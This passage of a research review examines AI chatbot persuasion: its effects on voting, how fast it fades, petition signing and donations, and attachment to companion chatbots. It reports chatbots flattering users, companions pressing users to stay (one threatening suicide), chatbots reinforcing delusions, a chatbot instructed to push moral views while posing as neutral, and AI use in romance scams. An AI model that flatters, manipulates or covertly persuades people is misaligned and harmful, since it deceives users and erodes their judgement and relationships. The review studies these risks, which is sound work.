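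The effect of a slanted answer on someone who asks about an election probably lies between Kalla's two results. If slanted answers reached only the 8% of adults who consult chatbots about elections, a 1-point shift in that group would move opinion among all adults by 0.08 points, and a 21-point shift would move it by 1.7. The lower end is much more plausible for the choice between two well-known candidates in November. If slanted answers had the same 0.58-point effect as visits and calls, they would move the overall vote by about 0.05 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

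Further down the ballot, voters may know nothing about the candidates for a judgeship or may never have heard of a proposed change to the county charter, so these are the contests where someone researching a whole ballot is most likely to need help. A voter who asks a chatbot about them may have no other source. Campaign contact moves votes on ballot measures by about three points. If a chatbot had the same effect on 8% of voters, the overall vote would shift by about a quarter of a point. The shift could be several times larger if voters simply copy the chatbot's recommendation, but nobody has measured whether they do.

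Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes the LLM Election Observatory, a dashboard built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tracks how popular chatbots respond to questions about the midterms. The dashboard can reveal a slant, or a sudden change after an update, but not whether the people who read the answers vote differently. To find that out, researchers would need to randomise the answers given to people who had come with their own questions, and only the chatbots' suppliers can easily do that.

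Chatbots could do some harm without changing anyone's mind. McQue reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and also getting basic facts about voting wrong. A candidate loses a vote if a supporter misses the registration deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date.

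## Whether the effects last and lead to action

A voter who changes her mind in September helps a campaign only if she still agrees with it in November and votes. Most chatbot experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation, which is too soon to show whether the change lasts or leads to action. Some researchers have gone back to their participants weeks or months later, and others have asked people to sign a petition or give money right after the chat. Most of the change in opinion fades within months. The effects on simple actions are large, but the methods that change opinions most aren't the ones that get people to act.

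### Ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared chatbots with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same British policies again, 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (-1.1 to 1.9), so it may have been zero. The AI's lead shrank from between five and six points to 1.5.

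The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion fades more slowly. If the humans had also kept 14%, their remaining effect would have been about one point, well within their confidence interval. The follow-up is better evidence that the AI's effect doesn't fade faster. Faster fading was plausible because a chatbot that sends 300 words in an instant leaves people little time to argue back, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that opinions adopted with less thought tend not to last as long.

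The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but they analyzed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original results. People who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the AI's remaining lead.

### Follow-ups after a few weeks

Other studies measured the effect sooner and found that more of it remained. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month for conversations about ten selected issues, and 42% for conversations about a wider range of issues.

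For the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, put the share retained after more than a month at 34%. They calculated it from each person's own ratings, using

$$t_2 - t_0 = a + b\,(t_1 - t_0) + c\,t_0$$

where $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the ratings before the chat, just after it and at the follow-up, and $b$ is the share retained. The advantage of this method is its sensitivity. It detected a lasting effect in 85% of the scenarios that Lin and colleagues simulated, while a plain comparison of the randomised groups did so in 41%.

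But the simulations include no error in the first two ratings. A participant might carelessly answer 40 when she means 50, then answer 50 after the chat and again a month later. The formula would count her as lastingly persuaded by ten points, although the chatbot had no effect on her. With enough slips like this, $b$ could be large even if no persuasion had lasted. Comparing the randomised groups avoids this problem and gives 26%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The results on voting intentions are just as unsettled. The chatbots' effect on the share of people intending to vote for Harris was about three points both just after the chat and at the follow-up, while their effect on intentions to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost exactly zero.

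The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* uses the one-third figure to answer critics who suspect that the shifts are volatile and inconsequential. The shifts may not be volatile, but they are small. The chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a third of that is 1.3 points.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) did more than most studies to rule out the possibility that participants were just being polite. In December 2024, 811 Americans chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about their country's support for Ukraine. For half of them, the chatbot argued for keeping support at its current level, the middle of seven options. A month later, 70% of the participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey, with a new design, filler questions and a different researcher's name on it. Those who had heard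 the arguments were still significantly closer to the middle than those who hadn't. They had no obvious reason to connect the survey with the chatbot, so they were unlikely to be trying to please anyone.

Two studies found that the effects did not fade. In one, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. This result first persuaded many researchers that AI could change minds permanently. It may be a special case, because the chatbot could rebut the specific evidence each person found convincing. Someone who learns that a photograph was faked has little reason to trust it again. A changed view on a tax may fade more easily, because the person will keep hearing arguments against it.

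*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides some evidence that the effect of a chatbot conversation hadn't disappeared two weeks later. The measure of how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. It also rose after a neutral chat, from -0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two increased only from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 participants, that increase is not evidence that the effect grew.

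| Study | Interval | Outcome | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 2 weeks | Moral judgements | No fading detected |
| Walter | 29 days on average | Distance from the middle position on Ukraine | Effect still significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | Agreement with British policies | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | Preference between Harris and Trump | 26% to 34% |
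| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | 2 months | Belief in a conspiracy theory | No fading detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | 5 to 10 months | Agreement with British policies | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, humans | 5 to 10 months | Agreement with British policies | 5%, possibly zero |

The effect on political opinions seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, not 14%. People may soon forget most of what a chatbot says but remember one or two points. This is a guess based on separate studies that used different models and issues, and testing it would require following the same people at several dates.

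### Why canvassing looks more durable

In the doorstep experiment on immigration, the effect after three to six months was about 70% as large as in the first survey. The chatbot figures are lower, at 40% after one month and 14% after ten months. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because canvassing researchers take their first measurement several days after the visit, and chatbot researchers take theirs within minutes.

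Suppose a conversation moves people by ten points, of which four remain after four days and three after three months. A canvassing researcher who first measured the effect at four days would report that 75% of it had lasted, while a chatbot researcher who first measured it right after the conversation would report 30%. Deep canvassing may well lose much of its effect before researchers first measure it.

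The studies also targeted different outcomes, mostly feelings about a group of people in deep canvassing and policy opinions in the British chatbot experiments. An opinion formed during a chat may fade more easily than a change in a long-held feeling. The participants differed as well, because the canvassing studies recruited people who agreed to a series of surveys about their community, while the chatbot studies recruited people who do online studies for pay.

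It's safer to compare the sizes of the effects that remain. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's remaining 1.9 points are about 0.08 standard deviations, close to the effect of the doorstep conversations about immigration. So a chatbot's effect may start several times larger than a canvasser's and end up about the same size, though the margins of error are wide enough that either remaining effect could actually be larger.

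These results partly explain Tadepalli's puzzle of why persuasion is so strong in studies and so hard to find outside them. The 13-point effect was measured when it was largest. By the following year, the effect to look for is two points, and only among people who had the conversation.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

Participants in these follow-ups had only one conversation about an issue as part of the experiment. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the practical importance of AI's advantage may depend on how often people talk to it, and that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

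Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose each conversation adds ten points, people have one a month, and 40% of whatever they have gained survives until the next. After the second conversation they are 14 points from where they started, and after the third 15.6. The total never passes

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7 \text{ points.}$$

Under these assumptions, a year of monthly conversations produces an effect about two-thirds larger than a single conversation does, measured right after the last one. Repeating the conversation mainly helps the persuader maintain the effect between conversations. The effect falls to four points just before the second conversation, but this low point rises each month and settles at nearly seven.

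The total effect of repeated conversations depends heavily on whether a small part of each effect is permanent and whether those parts add up. If each conversation adds a permanent two points, ten would move someone by 20 points. If later conversations only remind people of what they have already heard, ten would have the same lasting two-point effect as one. The second outcome seems more likely for a chatbot that repeats itself. A chatbot that remembers what it has said and brings new evidence each time might have a larger lasting effect.

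Walter's second experiment, on immigration, gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from adding arguments. Within the AI conversations, people who received more separate arguments moved less towards the middle. This doesn't show that the extra arguments reduced the movement, because the chatbot probably tries more arguments on stubborn participants. But it fits badly with the idea that each additional argument persuades as much as the last.

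*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording what happens when people return to the same topic. Its 770 Italian participants had four weekly conversations of ten turns each in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model and subject throughout (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). After every session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

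The data are valuable for studying how such conversations develop, but they can't be used to test whether persuasion accumulates. The study had no comparison group assigned to have only one conversation, or four about something else. The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and keep people on the subject, but no position to argue for. Participants were asked how much they had changed their minds, which is a poor substitute for asking their opinion before and after. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, so the participants were also unusually persistent.

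Kalla's eight-week experiment, which hid arguments in an everyday chatbot, is the closest thing to a randomised test of repeated exposure, and it found almost no effect. But the arguments were hidden and may have come up rarely, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of eight open conversations in eight weeks. Some participants in the British experiments had several open conversations, but within each experiment these were about different policies.

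None of these studies randomly assigned people to either one openly persuasive conversation or several on the same issue and compared the groups months later. This gap matters most for strongly held views. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a handful of interactions is unlikely to overturn such views, so researchers may have to follow people through many conversations over a long period.

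### Signing a real petition

The slow fading of effects matters less to a persuader who can get people to act before the chat ends. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes, about either the petition or something neutral. They could then sign the petition on a separate website.

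The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, or about one extra signature for every eight conversations, and by 19.7 points in the second, or about one for every five. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised petition experiments and found that the chats' effects match or exceed many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the studies differ too much for a strict ranking.

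The chat also led people to do other things for the organisation behind the petition. In the first experiment, they gave it 8p more from a bonus and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could have switched to another charity. The effect was weakest for the only task in the experiments that demanded sustained effort, a tedious one in which people could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money. The chat added only 2.3 clicks, and that gain was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

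### Why opinions and signatures came apart

The chatbots in the second experiment increased support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations, but increased signatures by nearly 20 points. The researchers also compared versions of the chatbots with different models and instructions, and the versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

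These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With eight versions, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate one. All eight versions also increased signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for opinion change to explain. And because the correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, they don't show that a person's opinion of a cause has no bearing on whether they sign.

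The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots with other instructions, but gained about the same number of signatures. In the second, giving facts was again among the best ways to change opinions but gained the fewest signatures, though still 16.2 percentage points more than the neutral chat, or about one extra signature for every six people. So the method that beats champion debaters at changing minds was no better than other methods at getting people to act.

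Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act (forming "implementation intentions") added 21.2 points. Starting with a small request and building up added 20.6 points. Religious recruiters did the same when they invited people to dinner, then to a weekend, and only later to move in. A chatbot that could mix all the methods added the most, 23.7 points, but this was only slightly more than the best single method. What the chatbot said mattered much less for signatures than for opinions.

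Hackenburg and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing between persuading people who are unconvinced and mobilising people who already agree. A list of facts might move someone from strong to mild opposition to nuclear disarmament, but she still won't sign a petition for it. Her neighbour, who has supported disarmament for years but has never been asked to sign, may do so as soon as somebody suggests it, even though his opinion can barely change. In the experiments, opinion change came mostly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern held after the researchers allowed for supporters having little room to move up the opinion scale.

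Human campaigners have found the same thing. Canvassers are better at getting supporters to vote than at winning over opponents. The Romanian doctors' experiment on vaccines also hints at this, because the method that changed patients' views the most wasn't the one that led the most patients to book an appointment.

The American election experiment found a smaller version of this pattern. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot rated themselves 2.2 points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked to a pro-Harris one. The equivalent difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Most people had already said they were certain to vote, and among those who hadn't, the differences were 4.0 and 5.2 points. Arguing with the other side's chatbot didn't reduce people's intention to vote. But intentions are easier to change than turnout, and in Canada neither candidate's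 chatbot clearly increased that candidate's supporters' intention to vote.

### A pound for Save the Children

The donation test compared the AI with professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with one of the canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

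Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI raised it by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave more.

The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Information was the least effective approach in the petition experiments, but the facts there were about the issue. Learning how many children go hungry may change what someone thinks about poverty, while learning what a pound buys gives them a reason to donate. The test didn't compare the two kinds of fact, so we can't tell how much of the AI's success came from the kind it used.

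About four and a half months later, participants who returned received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The AI's lead had fallen to 1.4 pence (interval -2.2 to 5.0), so a difference of a few pence may have remained, but most of the original gap had gone.

A fading effect hardly matters to the charity, because it keeps the first donation. A signature also stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. However, weeks can pass between a conversation and a vote on election day, so the effect may fade before the person votes. A chatbot, like a canvasser, could avoid this delay by talking to someone who has a postal ballot at hand, but these experiments didn't test that.

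### Cheap actions and paid attention

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the pound came from the researchers. Over its seven years with Save the Children, AppcoUK raised an average of about £36 of each donor's own money. The canvassers were therefore good at a harder task than the one at which the AI beat them, and they normally do it face to face. We don't know whether the AI would also win when people have to give their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues say the same about vaccination, changing a diet and other more demanding actions.

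Walter found no significant effect even on small actions. After the chat about Ukraine, participants could copy a ready-made message to their member of Congress, but so few did that the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. In the immigration experiment, participants could share a dollar with somebody who disagreed with them. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, whether they had talked to the AI, talked to a person or read a page of arguments. Neither result contradicts the petition experiments, because Walter's chatbot was meant to make people more moderate and never asked them to do anything. A change of opinion may not lead to action without a request to act.

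The participants were also paid to have the conversation, which limits the petition results as much as the opinion results. At the reply rate Tadepalli cites, a million texts about a petition would get 17,000 replies. If every reply led to a full conversation, an effect of 19.7 points would add about 3,300 signatures. A local petition could succeed with that many, but the signatures would probably come mostly from people who already agreed, and a plain text with a link to the petition might have reached many of them for less money.

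## Whether a chatbot can form the bond that recruiters rely on

Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments had only just started talking to the chatbot, so the results don't measure how persuasive it would be to someone fond of it. Other researchers have followed people who talk to chatbots every day, including users of companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or mentor. People become attached to chatbots, and chatbots often approve of behaviour that other people would criticise. The evidence that chatbots isolate people is weaker, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether becoming attached to a chatbot makes people easier for it to persuade.

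### Attachment after a month of conversations

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend people. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B by adjusting its internal activity. The friendliest version joked, talked about itself and expressed feelings, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half discussed politics.

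At the end of each week, people who had a friendly version of the chatbot agreed more strongly that they were sad the conversations were over, by 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. They also felt better understood, by 10 points, and saw the chatbot as more of a friend, by 14, although people on average still saw it as more of a tool than a friend.

The attachment didn't come from growing enjoyment. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting rose by an average of about two points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

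At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or leave at once for the same pay. Forty-four per cent stayed to say goodbye. The odds of staying were twice as high as in a separate study in which people had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness, and the friendly versions of the chatbot didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

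Moderately friendly chatbots produced the most attachment, more than very friendly ones. *CompanionSim* (2026) similarly reports that women in an American sample liked and trusted chatbots that behaved like companions less, and were especially put off when a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with them. Men showed no significant effect. But companies don't need to make their chatbots much friendlier to reach the level that produces the most attachment. On a scale where that level was 0.5, Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3.

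OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomised whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Most people didn't become dependent on it. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were more dependent by the end, but they may have talked more because they were already becoming attached.

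The two trials had different results on whether personal conversations create attachment. In the British trial, reliance on the chatbot was nearly 9 points higher among people who discussed their emotions than among people who discussed politics. In the ChatGPT trial, people given personal topics were slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything, after adjusting for time spent. The comparison groups may explain the difference, since people who can choose any topic may choose the ones they most enjoy.

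*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial suggesting that companion chatbots aren't addictive for most people. For 21 days, 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people who seek out a companion may be more susceptible than people assigned one. Julian De Freitas, whose work Harvard summarises, argues that companion users show all four signs of attachment that psychologists look for. Users want to stay close to the companion, feel distress at losing it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. One of the studies behind this claim covered only 14 users.

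The British trial also suggests that a minority of people were affected more than the average. About 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. Friendly versions added one such person for every 23 who used them, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotions. "Dependency" is a strong word, because even a small rise in sadness and a small drop in liking put someone in this group. But if these people are also the easiest to influence, the average effect of a friendly chatbot will be a poor measure of the harm it does.

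### Approval for whatever the user has done

Flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy, is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other users had judged the writer to be at fault. The models told the writer that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

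They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Several weeks of flattery seem to make a chatbot a serious rival to friends as a source of advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who used a chatbot discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging version. Those who used the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, but the gap was only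 0.13 points among those who used the flattering version.

This happened even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. In the British trial, adding memory of earlier conversations also had little effect on attachment. A recruiter who forgot a guest's name would lose the guest, but people seem to feel understood by a chatbot that responds approvingly, whether or not it has any memory of them.

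Making a chatbot friendlier may also make it more flattering. When Kirk and colleagues moved their model from the coldest setting they tested to the warmest, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%. A company could therefore make its chatbot more flattering while trying only to make it more likeable.

### Less time with other people

Recruiters isolated people by inviting them to a camp or a shared house. A chatbot can't do that, but it might take up time that people would have spent with friends, or answer questions they would have asked someone else. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. The study blocked more than thirty of these assistants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues,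 2026) instead surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The table compares these results with those of the earlier trials.

| Study | Comparison | Contact with other people | Loneliness, satisfaction or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI or one day, randomised | More people met in person without AI (0.18 SD) | Less lonely without AI (0.10 SD) |
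| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral chatbot, randomised | No clear difference in time spent | Less satisfied with social contact after flattery (0.20 SD) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly or cold chatbot, randomised | No clear difference on a measure combining social ties and loneliness | Same combined measure |
| Fang and colleagues | People who used ChatGPT more or less, not randomised | Heavier users socialised less | Heavier users were lonelier |
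| Zhang and colleagues | People more or less engaged with Character.AI, not randomised | More engaged users spent less time with people | More engaged users had lower well-being |

The first row is the best evidence that chatbots reduce human contact, because it compares people's ordinary use of AI with going without it. The effects are small, and people who knew they had given up AI might have reported being more sociable because they expected to be. But the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after those who had given it up could use AI again, among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

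Most participants used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, not for company. When they described what had changed, about 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. So a chatbot could reduce people's contact with each other even if its users don't become attached to it.

Zhang and colleagues studied people closer to those a recruiter would look for, but they measured both chatbot use and time with other people at the second survey, so they can't show which came first. People may have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of others. One user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) had moved away and "disconnected from society", but felt loved by a chatbot.

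Chris Edwards described being isolated at the Boonville camp, where a member listened in on his phone calls. Someone who uses a chatbot for hours can still ring a sceptical sister, but the danger is that they will feel less need to. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem with a flattering chatbot were more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort.

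### Company at any hour and pressure to stay

A chatbot is available in the middle of the night, when a human recruiter is asleep. Another user in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* enjoyed "having someone there for me 24/7". Constant availability is probably part of the appeal, but the trials didn't limit some people to certain hours, so they can't show how much it adds to attachment.

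Some companion apps also make it harder to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chats with a companion and then says goodbye. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including suggestions that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left and questions that pressed the user to answer. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports that such appeals can keep people talking longer.

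Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited people through online communities and public posts about their experiences, so the study shows that companions do this but not how often.

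A relationship that keeps intensifying resembles the series of small commitments that recruiters used. Research on human relationships gives only limited reason to expect such steps to work. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the research on commitment weak and notes that few experiments have directly tested whether liking someone makes people more likely to comply with that person's requests. In the petition experiments, starting with a small request worked, but no better than helping people plan when to sign.

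Small steps seem to lead people towards using chatbots more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who discussed an emotional experience with AI became more inclined to choose AI for support later, even if they hadn't chosen it the first time. In the British trial, a month with a friendly version raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, while a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. These steps benefit the company that sells the chatbot, but they don't by themselves bring anyone closer to a particular religion or party.

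### Agreeing with a delusion and pursuing a goal

*DelusionEval* (2026) describes press reports of users who, over a long series of conversations with a chatbot, came to believe in conspiracies, thought they had awakened a conscious AI, or saw divine significance in its messages. Its researchers obtained transcripts from 18 people who said they had been through such a "delusional spiral". They prepared 677 conversation histories from these transcripts and tested how current chatbots continued them. The chatbots still behaved in ways associated with the spirals.

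Researchers can't estimate how common the problem is from eighteen cases. They would need to know how many users develop delusions, and how many would have developed them without a chatbot. Some people might have found the same encouragement in a book or an online forum. The transcripts are better evidence of how a chatbot can make a delusion worse, because they show whether it questions a strange idea or builds on it.

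The Unification Church wanted all its converts to believe the same thing. A chatbot that affirms whatever people tell it, including their delusions, isn't recruiting them, because it will lead them in different directions. One user may become certain that he has made a great discovery, and another that her neighbours are spying on her. Both could be badly harmed, but a campaign can't win an election by making everyone more confident of what they already think.

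A persuader sometimes has to disagree with people, which risks losing their approval. In the spoken conversations about feminism, people enjoyed talking to a flattering chatbot more but didn't change their minds more. Mormon recruiters avoided this conflict by making friends with people before bringing up religion. A chatbot could do the same by flattering someone for a month before it raised a political issue.

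A chatbot can hide its goal in a single conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the persuasive chatbot had instructions to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while pushing people's moral judgements in a set direction without telling them. A chatbot that hid its goal during a month of friendly conversation would come much closer to what a recruiter does.

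### A friend without a community

A chatbot can offer friendship, but not the household and daily company of believers that converts to the Unification Church gained. Someone who closes the app still has the same colleagues and relatives, and may have to explain a new belief to them.

Leaving a chatbot is also easier than leaving a group. A member of a religious group who loses faith may lose a home, a job and most of their friends, and the people they know will hear about it. A chatbot user might miss the conversations badly, but nobody else needs to find out. This difference is probably the strongest reason to doubt that chatbots alone could hold people in a demanding movement for years.

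Users could build the missing community themselves. Fang and colleagues mention a Reddit community for AI companions with 2.3 million members. Most of them probably only read it occasionally, so its size is weak evidence of friendship. But a smaller group that met every evening to discuss what their chatbots had revealed could become friends. Those friendships could give members approval for believing and a reason not to leave, even if the belief had started with a chatbot.

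A human group could also have chatbots do the befriending. Criminals are already moving in this direction with romance-baiting scams, in which they build a relationship with someone online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on accounts from 145 insiders. All 34 who were interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. About 87% of the workforce handled the early conversations, which are repetitive and could be automated. Experienced people took over when it was time to get the money.

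The researchers also tested whether an AI could handle the earlier stage by itself. For a week, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a trained human and an AI posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). People also trusted the AI more. But the partners recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

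A religious or political group could divide the work in the same way, with a chatbot talking to thousands of lonely people for weeks and members inviting the keenest ones to dinner. This would get around the main limit on human recruitment, the time it takes to make a friend. It might save less money than it seems to, because the scammers said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Cheaper models would change that, and a group that doesn't use forced labour would start saving money sooner.

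### Are attached users easier to persuade?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that AI systems could become more influential if users grow more attached to them. Research on warmth comes fairly close to addressing this. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites work in which warm, competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity, while *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the findings on warmth as mixed. But a chatbot can be warm from its first sentence, while the recruitment studies concern friendships that developed over time.

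Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, measured how close people felt to a chatbot and how much it changed their beliefs. A chatbot called Drew made small talk with 120 people and told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of them got a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot, and a third from a web page. When Drew made the correction, people who had felt more comfortable telling it about themselves tended to change their minds more (a correlation of 0.38). There was no such link when the expert or the web page made the correction.

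That is what we'd expect if a bond makes people more willing to believe a particular chatbot. But Drew's corrections were no more effective on average than the other two kinds. The researchers also didn't randomise how close people felt to Drew, so people may have warmed to it because they found its explanations more convincing. The correlation comes from at most 40 people after about 15 minutes of conversation.

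The scam experiment lasted longer, but none of its participants received the same request from a partner they hardly knew. The AI may have succeeded because people trusted it, because it asked more skilfully, or because it recommended a more useful app.

Kirk and colleagues have collected the data that come closest to an answer. Every week, their participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those assigned to discuss politics also rated their support for a policy before and after the chatbot argued for it. Kirk and colleagues left the results on influence for a separate publication. Those results should show whether a friendly chatbot persuades people more than a cold one, and whether the difference grows over the month.

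Even a null result there wouldn't rule out a strong effect of attachment. Suppose a chatbot moves a person with no attachment by 10 points and a person at the top of the attachment scale by 20. The friendly versions raised sadness at parting by only 6 points out of 100, so they would add 0.6 points of persuasion. With about 800 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Repeated measurements would narrow it, but perhaps not enough to detect so small a difference. A positive result would be hard to interpret too, because the friendly versions may also flatter people more.

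A better study would recruit people who have already talked to a companion chatbot every day for months. Researchers could randomly assign some of them to hear an argument from their own companion and others to hear the same argument, word for word, from an unfamiliar chatbot. If friendship comes before belief, the companion should change more minds, and its advantage should be largest among the people who would miss it most.

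## How AI persuasion should be tested

Tests of persuasive AI go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots from four companies in August 2025, but three of the companies had newer models by November, so the researchers ran a second experiment. Anyone testing every new model will want a quick method, and the quickest is to pay people to have one conversation with the model and ask their opinion before and after. The field experiments show where this method can give wrong results.

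### Seven requirements

The table lists what a good test should include and the mistake researchers could make without it.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| A placebo conversation | Treating the effect of friendly attention, or of who stays to the end, as persuasion |
| Opinions measured in a survey that looks unrelated | Treating politeness as a change of mind |
| A follow-up after several months | Counting an effect that disappears before it matters |
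| Real actions | Assuming that whatever changes opinions most also changes behaviour most |
| Realistic uptake | Crediting the chatbot with attention that the researchers paid for |
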